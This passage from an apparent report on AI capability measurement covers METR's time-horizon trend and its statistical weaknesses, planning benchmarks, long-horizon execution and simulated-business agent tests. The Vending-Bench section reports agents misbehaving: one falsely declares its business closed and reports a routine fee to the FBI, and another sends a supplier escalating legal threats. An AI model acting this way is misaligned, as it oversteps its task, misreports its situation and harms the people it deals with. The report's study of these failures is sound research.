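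The replacement came on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The exponential growth had continued, though models remained weaker at work that calls for judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

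These two figures fit the earlier results. Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours, and Astra came out seven and a half months later, in September. Growth at that rate would have raised the horizon from 12 hours to about 50, close to a working week. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 25 hours.

### Doubts about the human times

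All of these figures depend on the times that METR assigns to its tasks, and many of those times are rough. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks have no valid measured time, sometimes because too few people succeeded. Measured times are scarcest for the longest tasks, the range that the leading models have now reached. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

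A METR research note estimates that 80% of individual attempt times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task that an expert puts at 12 hours could therefore easily take three hours or 48 hours.

Such errors probably inflate the longest horizons. The longest tasks on the list are there partly because someone overestimated them, so they are probably shorter than their labels, and a model that solves them gets too long a horizon. METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This suggests that removing the error would lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. In a simpler check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent models' horizons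 fell by only 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated tasks cannot be the main reason for the long horizons.

Discarding failed attempts, as METR does, has the opposite effect. Suppose two engineers finish a task in two hours and two others give up after five. METR records two hours, although a typical engineer would evidently need longer. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) found in a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%.

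ErnestScribbler also allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's method treats as exact. This widened the confidence intervals by 14%, which is small compared with their existing width. An error shared by all the human times would matter more. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be 5 hours or 28 hours.

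### The shape of the curve and the shortage of long tasks

Even with perfect human times, the answer would depend on the curve. A logistic curve implies near-certain success on very easy tasks, but models sometimes fail those too, and each such failure adds a heavy penalty to the fit. The GPT-5 curve gives a 1.8% chance of failing a one-minute task, and a failure there adds about 4 points to the penalty. With b twice as large, the chance would be 0.03% and the failure would add about 8 points. A few failures on easy tasks therefore push the fit towards a flatter curve, which can cross the 50% line at a much longer task length.

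METR demonstrated the consequence by altering Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR also found a mistake in its fitting program that had made all the curves slightly too flat. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

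METR argues in its defence that nearly all of these alternatives give results inside the published intervals. That is true, but the intervals are very wide. When METR tested the curves on tasks left out of the fit, the version in which all models share one value of b performed best, so fitting a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. None of the 228 tasks is longer than 30 hours, and a few tasks can change a leading model's result. About 15% of the tasks are public. When METR left those out, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from five public machine-learning problems called RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of them, which Opus 4.5 had always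 failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's best explanation is that Opus 4.6 is especially good at problems of this type, where the aim is to make something run faster or score higher.

When a model passes almost every task, there are too few failures to show where its success declines, so its horizon could be anywhere beyond the longest tasks. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours on a test with no task half that long. METR added longer tasks in November to address this, but timing a single attempt means paying people for days of work. The new tasks' lengths are largely estimates, so the earlier problems with human times are likely to return at a larger scale.

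### Longer tasks are not always harder

METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate both the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. In their version, an AI model's chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty. They let the data determine how difficulty changes with human time, requiring only that difficulty never falls as human time increases.

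Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. A 25-minute task was hardly harder for AI models than a 3-minute one. A small gain in ability could therefore move a model's horizon from one end of this range to the other, which would look like a large jump on the chart. To check that they had not simply fitted noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both of their statistical models did better than METR's shared-slope curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these, the new horizon estimate lay outside METR's confidence interval.

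This objection casts serious doubt on the hours in the older part of the chart, but little on the overall trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon and rescaled the axis, the points almost coincided with METR's. A model's estimated ability depends on its results across all tasks, so a flat stretch in one place has little effect on it. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Leading models had also passed the flat region by the spring of 2025. But longer tasks may not keep to a straight line, and a second flat stretch somewhere above 30 hours would produce another leap in measured horizons.

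Lewis (2026) objects more broadly, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, that no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of capability, in the way that a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. Whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down therefore depends on the measure. This objection also applies to the time horizon. Its unit means something outside the test, so "the horizon doubled" is a definite claim about the length of tasks, but it doesn't follow that the model became twice as capable.

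### Other kinds of work

METR's time horizons apply to software and closely related work. In 2025, METR compared nine benchmarks from several fields and found that horizons grew exponentially on most of them but differed greatly in length. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. At that ratio, a model with GPT-5's software horizon of 137 minutes would have had a computer-use horizon of about one and a half to three and a half minutes. Models have since improved greatly at computer use, as the OSWorld scores show, but METR still expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

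In some fields the measure hardly works. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time is a poor guide to difficulty in questions about videos. A person may need an hour to watch a film before answering an easy question about it. They also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of paid work. If human time does not predict a model's success, the curve is almost level, and the point where it crosses 50% means little.

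Progress may also be faster in software than in other fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement on three measures that were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way where answers are harder to check.

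In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares projections from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models, 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own research work. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and not from METR's measurements, so an error in the conversion would also contribute to the gap. METR says that its tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs and that agents do worse on messy ones. It has never recommended reading the chart as a forecast for office work, and Naam's comparison is strong evidence against doing so.

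### Why the trend is firmer than the hours

Many of the errors described above change all the horizons by a similar factor. If METR's engineers were so fast that every task should count as twice as long, GPT-4's horizon would double, and so would that of every later model, but the doubling time would stay the same. This explains the main result of ErnestScribbler, which is that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, including those that changed the horizons themselves by a factor of two or more.

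Errors in the recorded task times distort the trend only if they vary with task length. If the times for the longest tasks are overestimated, growth has been slower than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may instead have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers. The times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and growth would have been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

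The fitting procedure does not create the trend, because release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian note. They do not dispute the exponential growth. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It did not fit a curve that eventually levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

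The growth is more certain than its speed. The estimated speed depends on which models and tasks METR includes, as the figures in its January 2026 update show. In the version 1.1 column, the figure for models since 2019 uses the older estimates for the three earliest models.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
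| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR's original chart showed a doubling time of seven months. Press reports in November 2026 gave it as four months, which is roughly the version 1.1 figure for models since 2023. The reported new figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the last two values in the version 1.1 column, so it is not clear evidence that growth has recently sped up or slowed down.

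Forecasts depend heavily on which doubling time is used. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in autumn 2026, a doubling time of 196 days gives about 145 hours a year later, nearly a month of full-time work, while one of 89 days gives about 700 hours, or more than four months. In January 2026, the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 to allow for the faster recent growth, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was already halfway to the central guess, and in November Astra's horizon was reported as a working week, or about 40 hours.

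The horizon is much less useful for choosing between two particular models. Opus 4.5's estimate is 320 minutes (5.3 hours), which is also the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6. Because both models attempted the same tasks, comparing their results task by task can show that the newer one is better even when the intervals overlap, but not that it can handle tasks twice as long.

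## What planning means and how plans are checked

METR's time horizon and other scores for whole tasks do not show how much of a model's success comes from planning. To study planning alone, researchers use a definition from automated planning, a branch of AI decades older than language models.

### States, actions and a goal

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives the simplest version of the definition. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, such as "block C is on block A". An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A planning problem consists of the available actions, an initial state and a goal. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if each action's preconditions are true at that point in the sequence and the final state meets the goal.

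Their main example is Blocksworld, in which a single hand moves blocks around a table. It has four actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table, nothing is on X, the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table, the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, nothing is on X, the hand is empty | The hand holds X, nothing is on Y |
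| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, nothing is on Y | X is on Y, the hand is empty |

Suppose block C stands on block A, block B stands beside them, and the hand is empty. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan is valid:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C. All three blocks are now on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B. The tower is complete.

The solver has to work out that B must move before A, although the goal does not specify an order. A solver that starts with the first half of the goal might unstack C, put it down, pick up A and stack A on B. The rules permit all four actions, but a plan that stops here is invalid because B is not on C, and a plan that continues with "pick up B" is invalid because A is on B.

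Three blocks can stand in only 13 arrangements, so a solver could try them all. Ten blocks can stand in about 59 million.

### Validators and answer keys

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. Researchers write the problem in a formal notation, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and a program called a validator works through the plan one action at a time. The validator in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) rejects a plan if it cannot read a line as an action, if an action's preconditions are not met, or if the final state does not meet the goal. It gives no partial credit. It accepts any valid plan because it does not need a reference solution.

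Comparing a plan with an answer key is less reliable. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines Natural Plan, Google's benchmark of everyday scheduling problems. Some of its calendar problems have several correct answers, but the key lists only one. In its trip problems, the key counts a day of travel as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 counted it only for the city of departure. GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% on the trip problems and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.4%. The counting rule probably explains more of that gap than planning ability does.

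La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to compare the plans with the answer key. When it graded the same answers three times, the score varied by up to 12 percentage points.

### Recall, execution and programming

A model can produce a valid plan without planning if its training data contained the solution to the same puzzle, or to one that differs only in the names. Similarly, most people who can solve a Rubik's cube learned the method from someone else, and models are trained on far more puzzle solutions than any person has read.

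Carrying out a plan is also a separate ability from making one, as the Lisbon example showed. A model that receives a correct procedure only has to follow the steps.

A model can also avoid planning by writing a program that searches for a plan, or by translating the problem into PDDL for an existing planner. This is often the best choice. On a disguised form of Blocksworld, GPT-5.4 solved 33.3% of the problems alone and 100% when La Malfa and colleagues' system had it write PDDL for a planner. The second score measures how well the model described the problem, since the planner did the searching. Models can also get the description wrong. On hard cases of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% alone but only 20% through the planner.

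### PlanBench and its disguised problems

PlanBench's best-known test has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 wrote valid plans for 34.3% of them. Choosing actions well requires predicting their results, and GPT-4 also struggled with this simpler task. Given a series of actions, it predicted the resulting state correctly 31.8% of the time.

To separate planning from recall, Valmeekam and colleagues made disguised versions of Blocksworld, including Mystery Blocksworld. They replaced the names of actions and facts with misleading words or random strings but left the rules unchanged. An ordinary planning program doesn't use the meaning of names, so the original and disguised versions are the same problem for it.

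Language models did far worse on the disguised version. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported that, among models without built-in reasoning training, Llama 3.1 405B did best on the plain problems, solving 62.6% of them, but it solved only 0.8% of the disguised ones. None of these models reached 5% on the disguised problems. Giving GPT-4 a key that translated the strange words back into the familiar ones raised its score only to 10%.

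In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before it answers, did much better than earlier models. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% of a new version with random names, which could not have been in its training data. It solved 23.6% of the plain problems that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a free planner, solved all the standard problems in about a quarter of a second each.

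A lower score when problems are disguised does not by itself show that a model relied on recall, because meaningless names also make the rules harder to follow, as they would for a person. Debnath and colleagues examined this by renaming a growing share of the terms in 40 Blocksworld problems. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 67.5% with the ordinary names, 47.5% with half of them replaced, and 40.0% with all of them replaced. The extra failures came from badly formed actions and actions that the rules did not permit. The exact figures are uncertain with so few problems, but the model still solved many of them with every term renamed, so it was doing more than matching words.

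### Language models against specialised planners

PlanBench is now too easy for some models. La Malfa and colleagues report 97.0% for Gemini 3 Flash on Mystery Blocksworld without a planner. Their 33.3% for GPT-5.4 is lower than o1-preview's score in 2024, which suggests that the set-up or the grading model lowered GPT-5.4's result.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp give firmer evidence in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), and have since extended it to Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. A validator checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, regardless of its length.

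| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu won one of the competition's tracks in 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it on problems with ordinary names and came within three problems of it on those with random names. Google has since released Gemini 4, so current performance is probably higher.

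Recall could still explain part of this. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified four of the eight disguised domains, such as Sokoban from a grid with movable objects, but never the other four. The disguise reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its success came mainly from recognising domains, the drop should have been larger in those it never identified.

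The models did better on some kinds of problem than on others. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On 45 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Each planner ran on one processor core for at most half an hour, while the models needed clusters of specialised chips and far more energy. Planners also have a clear advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

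### Travel and shopping under constraints: DeepPlanning

PlanBench gives the model every relevant fact in the question, and its block-stacking problems involve no prices or opening hours. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the Lisbon trip, with 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. The model has to look up trains, hotels, products and coupons in a database, then produce an itinerary timed to the minute or a filled shopping cart.

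Many of the constraints apply to the plan as a whole. A flight may have two seats left for a party of four, or a museum may be closed on the only free afternoon. When a coupon makes a cart with a more expensive item cheaper overall, choosing the lowest price for each item gives the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues started each task from a solution, then added conditions and adjusted the database until exactly one best answer remained.

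For travel, a language model converts the itinerary into a fixed format. Code then runs 21 checks of whether the trip is feasible, grouped into eight areas such as opening hours and costs, and also checks whether it meets the user's own requests. A plan counts as fully correct only if it passes every check. For shopping, the code compares the cart with the correct one. The table gives average scores in per cent.

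| Model | Travel: feasibility | Travel: user's requests | Travel: fully correct | Shopping: right items | Shopping: fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 88.5 | 83.3 | 35.0 | 84.8 | 54.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 79.3 | 70.9 | 22.7 | 80.0 | 45.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1 | 57.7 | 5.9 | 80.6 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 54.3 | 29.9 | 0.4 | 58.6 | 8.6 |

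GPT-5.2 scored highest overall, averaging 44.6% fully correct across the two domains. With reasoning turned off, it averaged 4.5%, so a DeepPlanning score means little without the reasoning effort setting.

Most of the gap between the high partial scores and the low share of correct plans arises because a correct plan must pass every check. If GPT-5.2 had passed each of the eight feasibility areas 88.5% of the time, independently of the others, it would have passed all eight in 0.885^8, or 38%, of tasks. If it had also met the user's requests in 83.3% of those, its plans would have been correct in 31% of all tasks. The actual figure was 35.0%. Zhang and colleagues interpret the gap as a weakness in combining good parts into a coherent whole.

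DeepPlanning's study of 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 is better evidence for the claim. It found that problems with the whole plan, such as overlapping appointments or a missed combination of coupons, were the most common kind in both domains. Some failures, however, began before any planning. The model might never look up the travel time between two sights, or might find a price of ¥100 and write ¥150 in the itinerary. DeepPlanning therefore measures research and accurate reporting along with planning.

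### Whole plans, next steps and impossible tasks: the Agent Planning Benchmark

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates planning from action by asking models for plans without running them. Its 4,209 cases come from 22 fields and include text, images and video. In 1,109 cases, the model writes a complete plan with every tool call. In another 900, it is given the record of a partly finished task and proposes the next one to three steps. The remaining cases add irrelevant tools, break a tool the model needs, or make the task impossible. A language model grades the plans because no validator could check such varied work.

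Among the 12 models, GPT-5 did best on whole plans, with 74.5% correct, and scored 77.4% on next steps. GPT-4o scored 57.6% on next steps but only 19.5% on whole plans. So an older model can look competent when it reacts to one result at a time but usually fail to plan the whole task in advance. Irrelevant tools also lowered scores more on whole plans, where GPT-5 fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, than on next steps, where it fell from 85.3% to 78.7%.

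Sun and colleagues made tasks impossible by adding contradictory conditions, leaving out information, removing a necessary tool, or withholding an image. The right response is to decline. These are the percentages of impossible tasks that five of the models declined.

| Model | Contradiction | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 | 89 |
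| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 | 65 | 75 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 39 | 30 | 64 |

Most models notice a contradiction stated in the request but often fail to notice when something is missing. Models that plan better are not always better at noticing these problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct whole plans more than three times as often as GPT-4o but declined fewer of the impossible tasks.

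A model that declined every task would score 100% on the impossible ones, so testers also need to know how often it declines tasks that can be done. Valmeekam and colleagues measured both rates for o1-preview in 2024. With random names, it recognised 16% of the impossible Blocksworld problems and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. With ordinary names, it recognised 27% of the impossible problems and called none of the solvable ones impossible.

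Sun and colleagues compared the grades that plans received with the results of carrying them out. They had three models write plans for 200 customer service tasks from tau²-bench, revise them after criticism, and carry out both versions. For GPT-4o, the share of plans graded correct rose from 35.0% to 65.5%, while its average reward for the finished tasks rose only from 0.56 to 0.63. The grades seem to measure something useful, but much of what determines success happens after the plan is written. The critic was Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o, and its advice may have helped in ways the grades do not capture.

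### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models trained to reason have a basic limit. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles that can be enlarged one piece at a time.

The dispute centred on the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of n disks of different sizes stands on one of three pegs, and the solver has to move it to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the solver must first move the other n − 1 disks to the spare peg. It then moves the largest disk, and finally moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves M(n) is therefore

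M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

Since M(1) = 1, this gives M(n) = 2^n − 1. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

The collapse in accuracy is undisputed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost perfect accuracy with five disks, and the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, even though the puzzles were getting harder. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks". That conclusion depends on several premises besides the collapse in accuracy.

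They assumed that the models had enough room to answer. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) summarises the widespread objection that the list of moves grows exponentially and soon approaches a model's maximum output length. The limit was 64,000 tokens, and the models were told to give the full list of moves in both the reasoning and the final answer. At roughly ten tokens per move, two copies of a 13-disk solution would take about 164,000 tokens, so the objection is sound for the largest puzzles. Apple's revised paper drops those with more than 12 disks. But output limits cannot explain the collapse at eight disks, where two copies of the solution would take only about 5,000 tokens and the first wrong move came at around move 40.

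Another objection was that models choose tokens with some randomness, so a long list gives a rare error many chances to occur. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off. It solved none of its attempts at eight disks, compared with 18.2% when randomness was on. Randomness was therefore not the main cause of the failures, although a model's most likely next token can also be wrong.

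The puzzles also had to be solvable. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. Critics pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three, so a model that correctly called the puzzle impossible would have scored zero. Apple removed these cases. But the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves.

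The last premise was that the failures showed an inability to reason. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method into the prompt, the models failed at about the same sizes as before. In a preliminary test, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Apple replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one proves little about reasoning.

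Both sides are partly right, but neither result shows whether a model can find a plan. The model may have recalled the program, as Apple suggests. Listing the moves is execution, because the Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule: move the smallest disk on every second turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and in between make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The *Comment* likewise warns against treating a solution's length as a measure of its difficulty. A model that fails even when given the method has trouble following the steps. That is a weakness in a model meant for long jobs, but the test is poor evidence about planning. Three-pair River Crossing is better evidence, because the solver has to search for safe combinations and the answer is short.

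Later models have solved problems well beyond the sizes at which the 2025 models collapsed. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a range of Tower of Hanoi puzzles alone and 91% with a planner. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem, which is longer than the solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. One plan does not show that GPT-5 can do this reliably, but it rules out a fixed limit of a few hundred steps for language models.

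## Carrying out a plan over hundreds of steps

GPT-5 wrote its 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem in which every step was certain to work as the rules described. In longer jobs outside puzzles, an agent also has to follow its plan, notice when a step has gone wrong, and revise the plan when circumstances change. Researchers have studied execution alone by giving models the plan, and all of these abilities together in simulated businesses.

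### If every step has to succeed

The simplest model gives each step the same probability p of success and assumes that a single error ruins the task. An agent then completes n steps with probability p^n. The formula looks like pass^k, but n counts the steps within one attempt. The number of steps that the agent can complete with probability s is

n = ln s / ln p

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed with 50% probability |
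|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,931 |

Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can finish. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue that short tests therefore make progress look slower than it is. A rise in accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% barely shows on a benchmark of single questions, but it increases the length of task an agent has a 50% chance of finishing from 69 steps to 138. METR's time horizon could keep doubling even as accuracy on single steps improves by less and less.

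METR's results for GPT-5 do not fit the formula well. If GPT-5 ran the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of human working time, its 137-minute horizon would imply a 9% chance of completing an eight-hour task. METR's fitted curve gives 26%. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the average success rate over easy and hard tasks falls more slowly than p^n.

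The formula can also be too pessimistic because agents repair some of their errors. If an agent goes wrong on 1% of steps but finds and fixes nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, so its 50% point is 693 steps instead of 69. But the formula can be too optimistic if one error makes the next more likely.

### Execution when the plan is supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The sequence of words is the plan, so the model only has to carry it out.

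With reasoning turned off, all but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. Larger models lasted longer, although smaller ones were nearly as good at a single step. Accuracy on individual turns, p, also fell as the task went on instead of staying constant.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the record of earlier turns with one in which a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free record, accuracy was still lower than on turn 1, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they added errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed almost no decline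 due to length, but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since another wrong total is more likely after a series of wrong totals. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

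Telling models to check their work was less effective. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checking filled their context window sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, but only because the latest total contains everything the model needs for this task, whereas an agent repairing a program may need to know what it tried an hour ago.

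The researchers also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Under the p^n model, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success on this task is necessary for long jobs but far from sufficient. Real agents choose among many actions and can undo some mistakes. The researchers also examined records of failed attempts on three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They looked for agents that kept repeating a mistake, but an agent might do that because it misunderstood the task, so the estimate is weak evidence of self-conditioning.

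### Running a vending machine: Vending-Bench

An agent running a simulated business has time to recover from errors, because few of them bankrupt the business immediately. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and direct a second agent that stocked the machine. A language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated sales from factors such as price, weather and the day of the week. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and the score was the agent's cash plus the value of its unsold goods.

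Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing.

The failures usually began with a small misunderstanding. For example, a supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. It only needed to wait, but in one run Sonnet announced that the business had closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. OpenAI's o3-mini started describing its tool calls in ordinary text and made no valid call for about 1,300 messages. Recoveries were rare, but hundreds of messages after declaring that the business had failed, Gemini 2.0 Flash noticed the date on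 a delivery email and resumed sales.

The agents could see only their most recent 30,000 tokens, but Backlund and Petersson found little connection between the day this memory filled up and the day sales stopped. Sonnet's sales continued for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up. Self-conditioning could explain these breakdowns, but the experiment did not test for it.

The current version, Vending-Bench 2, simulates a year of business and scores agents by their final bank balance. It adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515, give or take $1,074, according to the leaderboard on *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by Andon Labs, which runs the test. An agent that stopped selling after a few weeks could not earn that much, so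 the early collapses of 2025 have probably become much rarer among leading models.

Newer models do not always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives an average of $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with $11,182 for Opus 5. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's result.

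### Remembering which clients to avoid: YC-Bench

In Vending-Bench, a badly chosen price affects sales the next day. He, Jain and colleagues (2026) designed *YC-Bench*, in which some mistakes take longer to show. The agent runs a startup for a simulated year with $200,000 and eight employees. It accepts contracts from six clients, assigns staff to the work, and pays wages that rise with every completed contract.

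About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the workload grows to at least three times the advertised amount, and a missed deadline costs 35% of the promised fee. The agent has to identify these clients from its own failures. It sees only the last 20 turns of its history, plus any notes it has kept.

Of the 12 models, each tested in three runs, only three consistently finished above the starting $200,000. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million at about one eleventh of the computing cost, and GPT-5.4 averaged more than $1 million. Seven models averaged less than they started with, and 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy.

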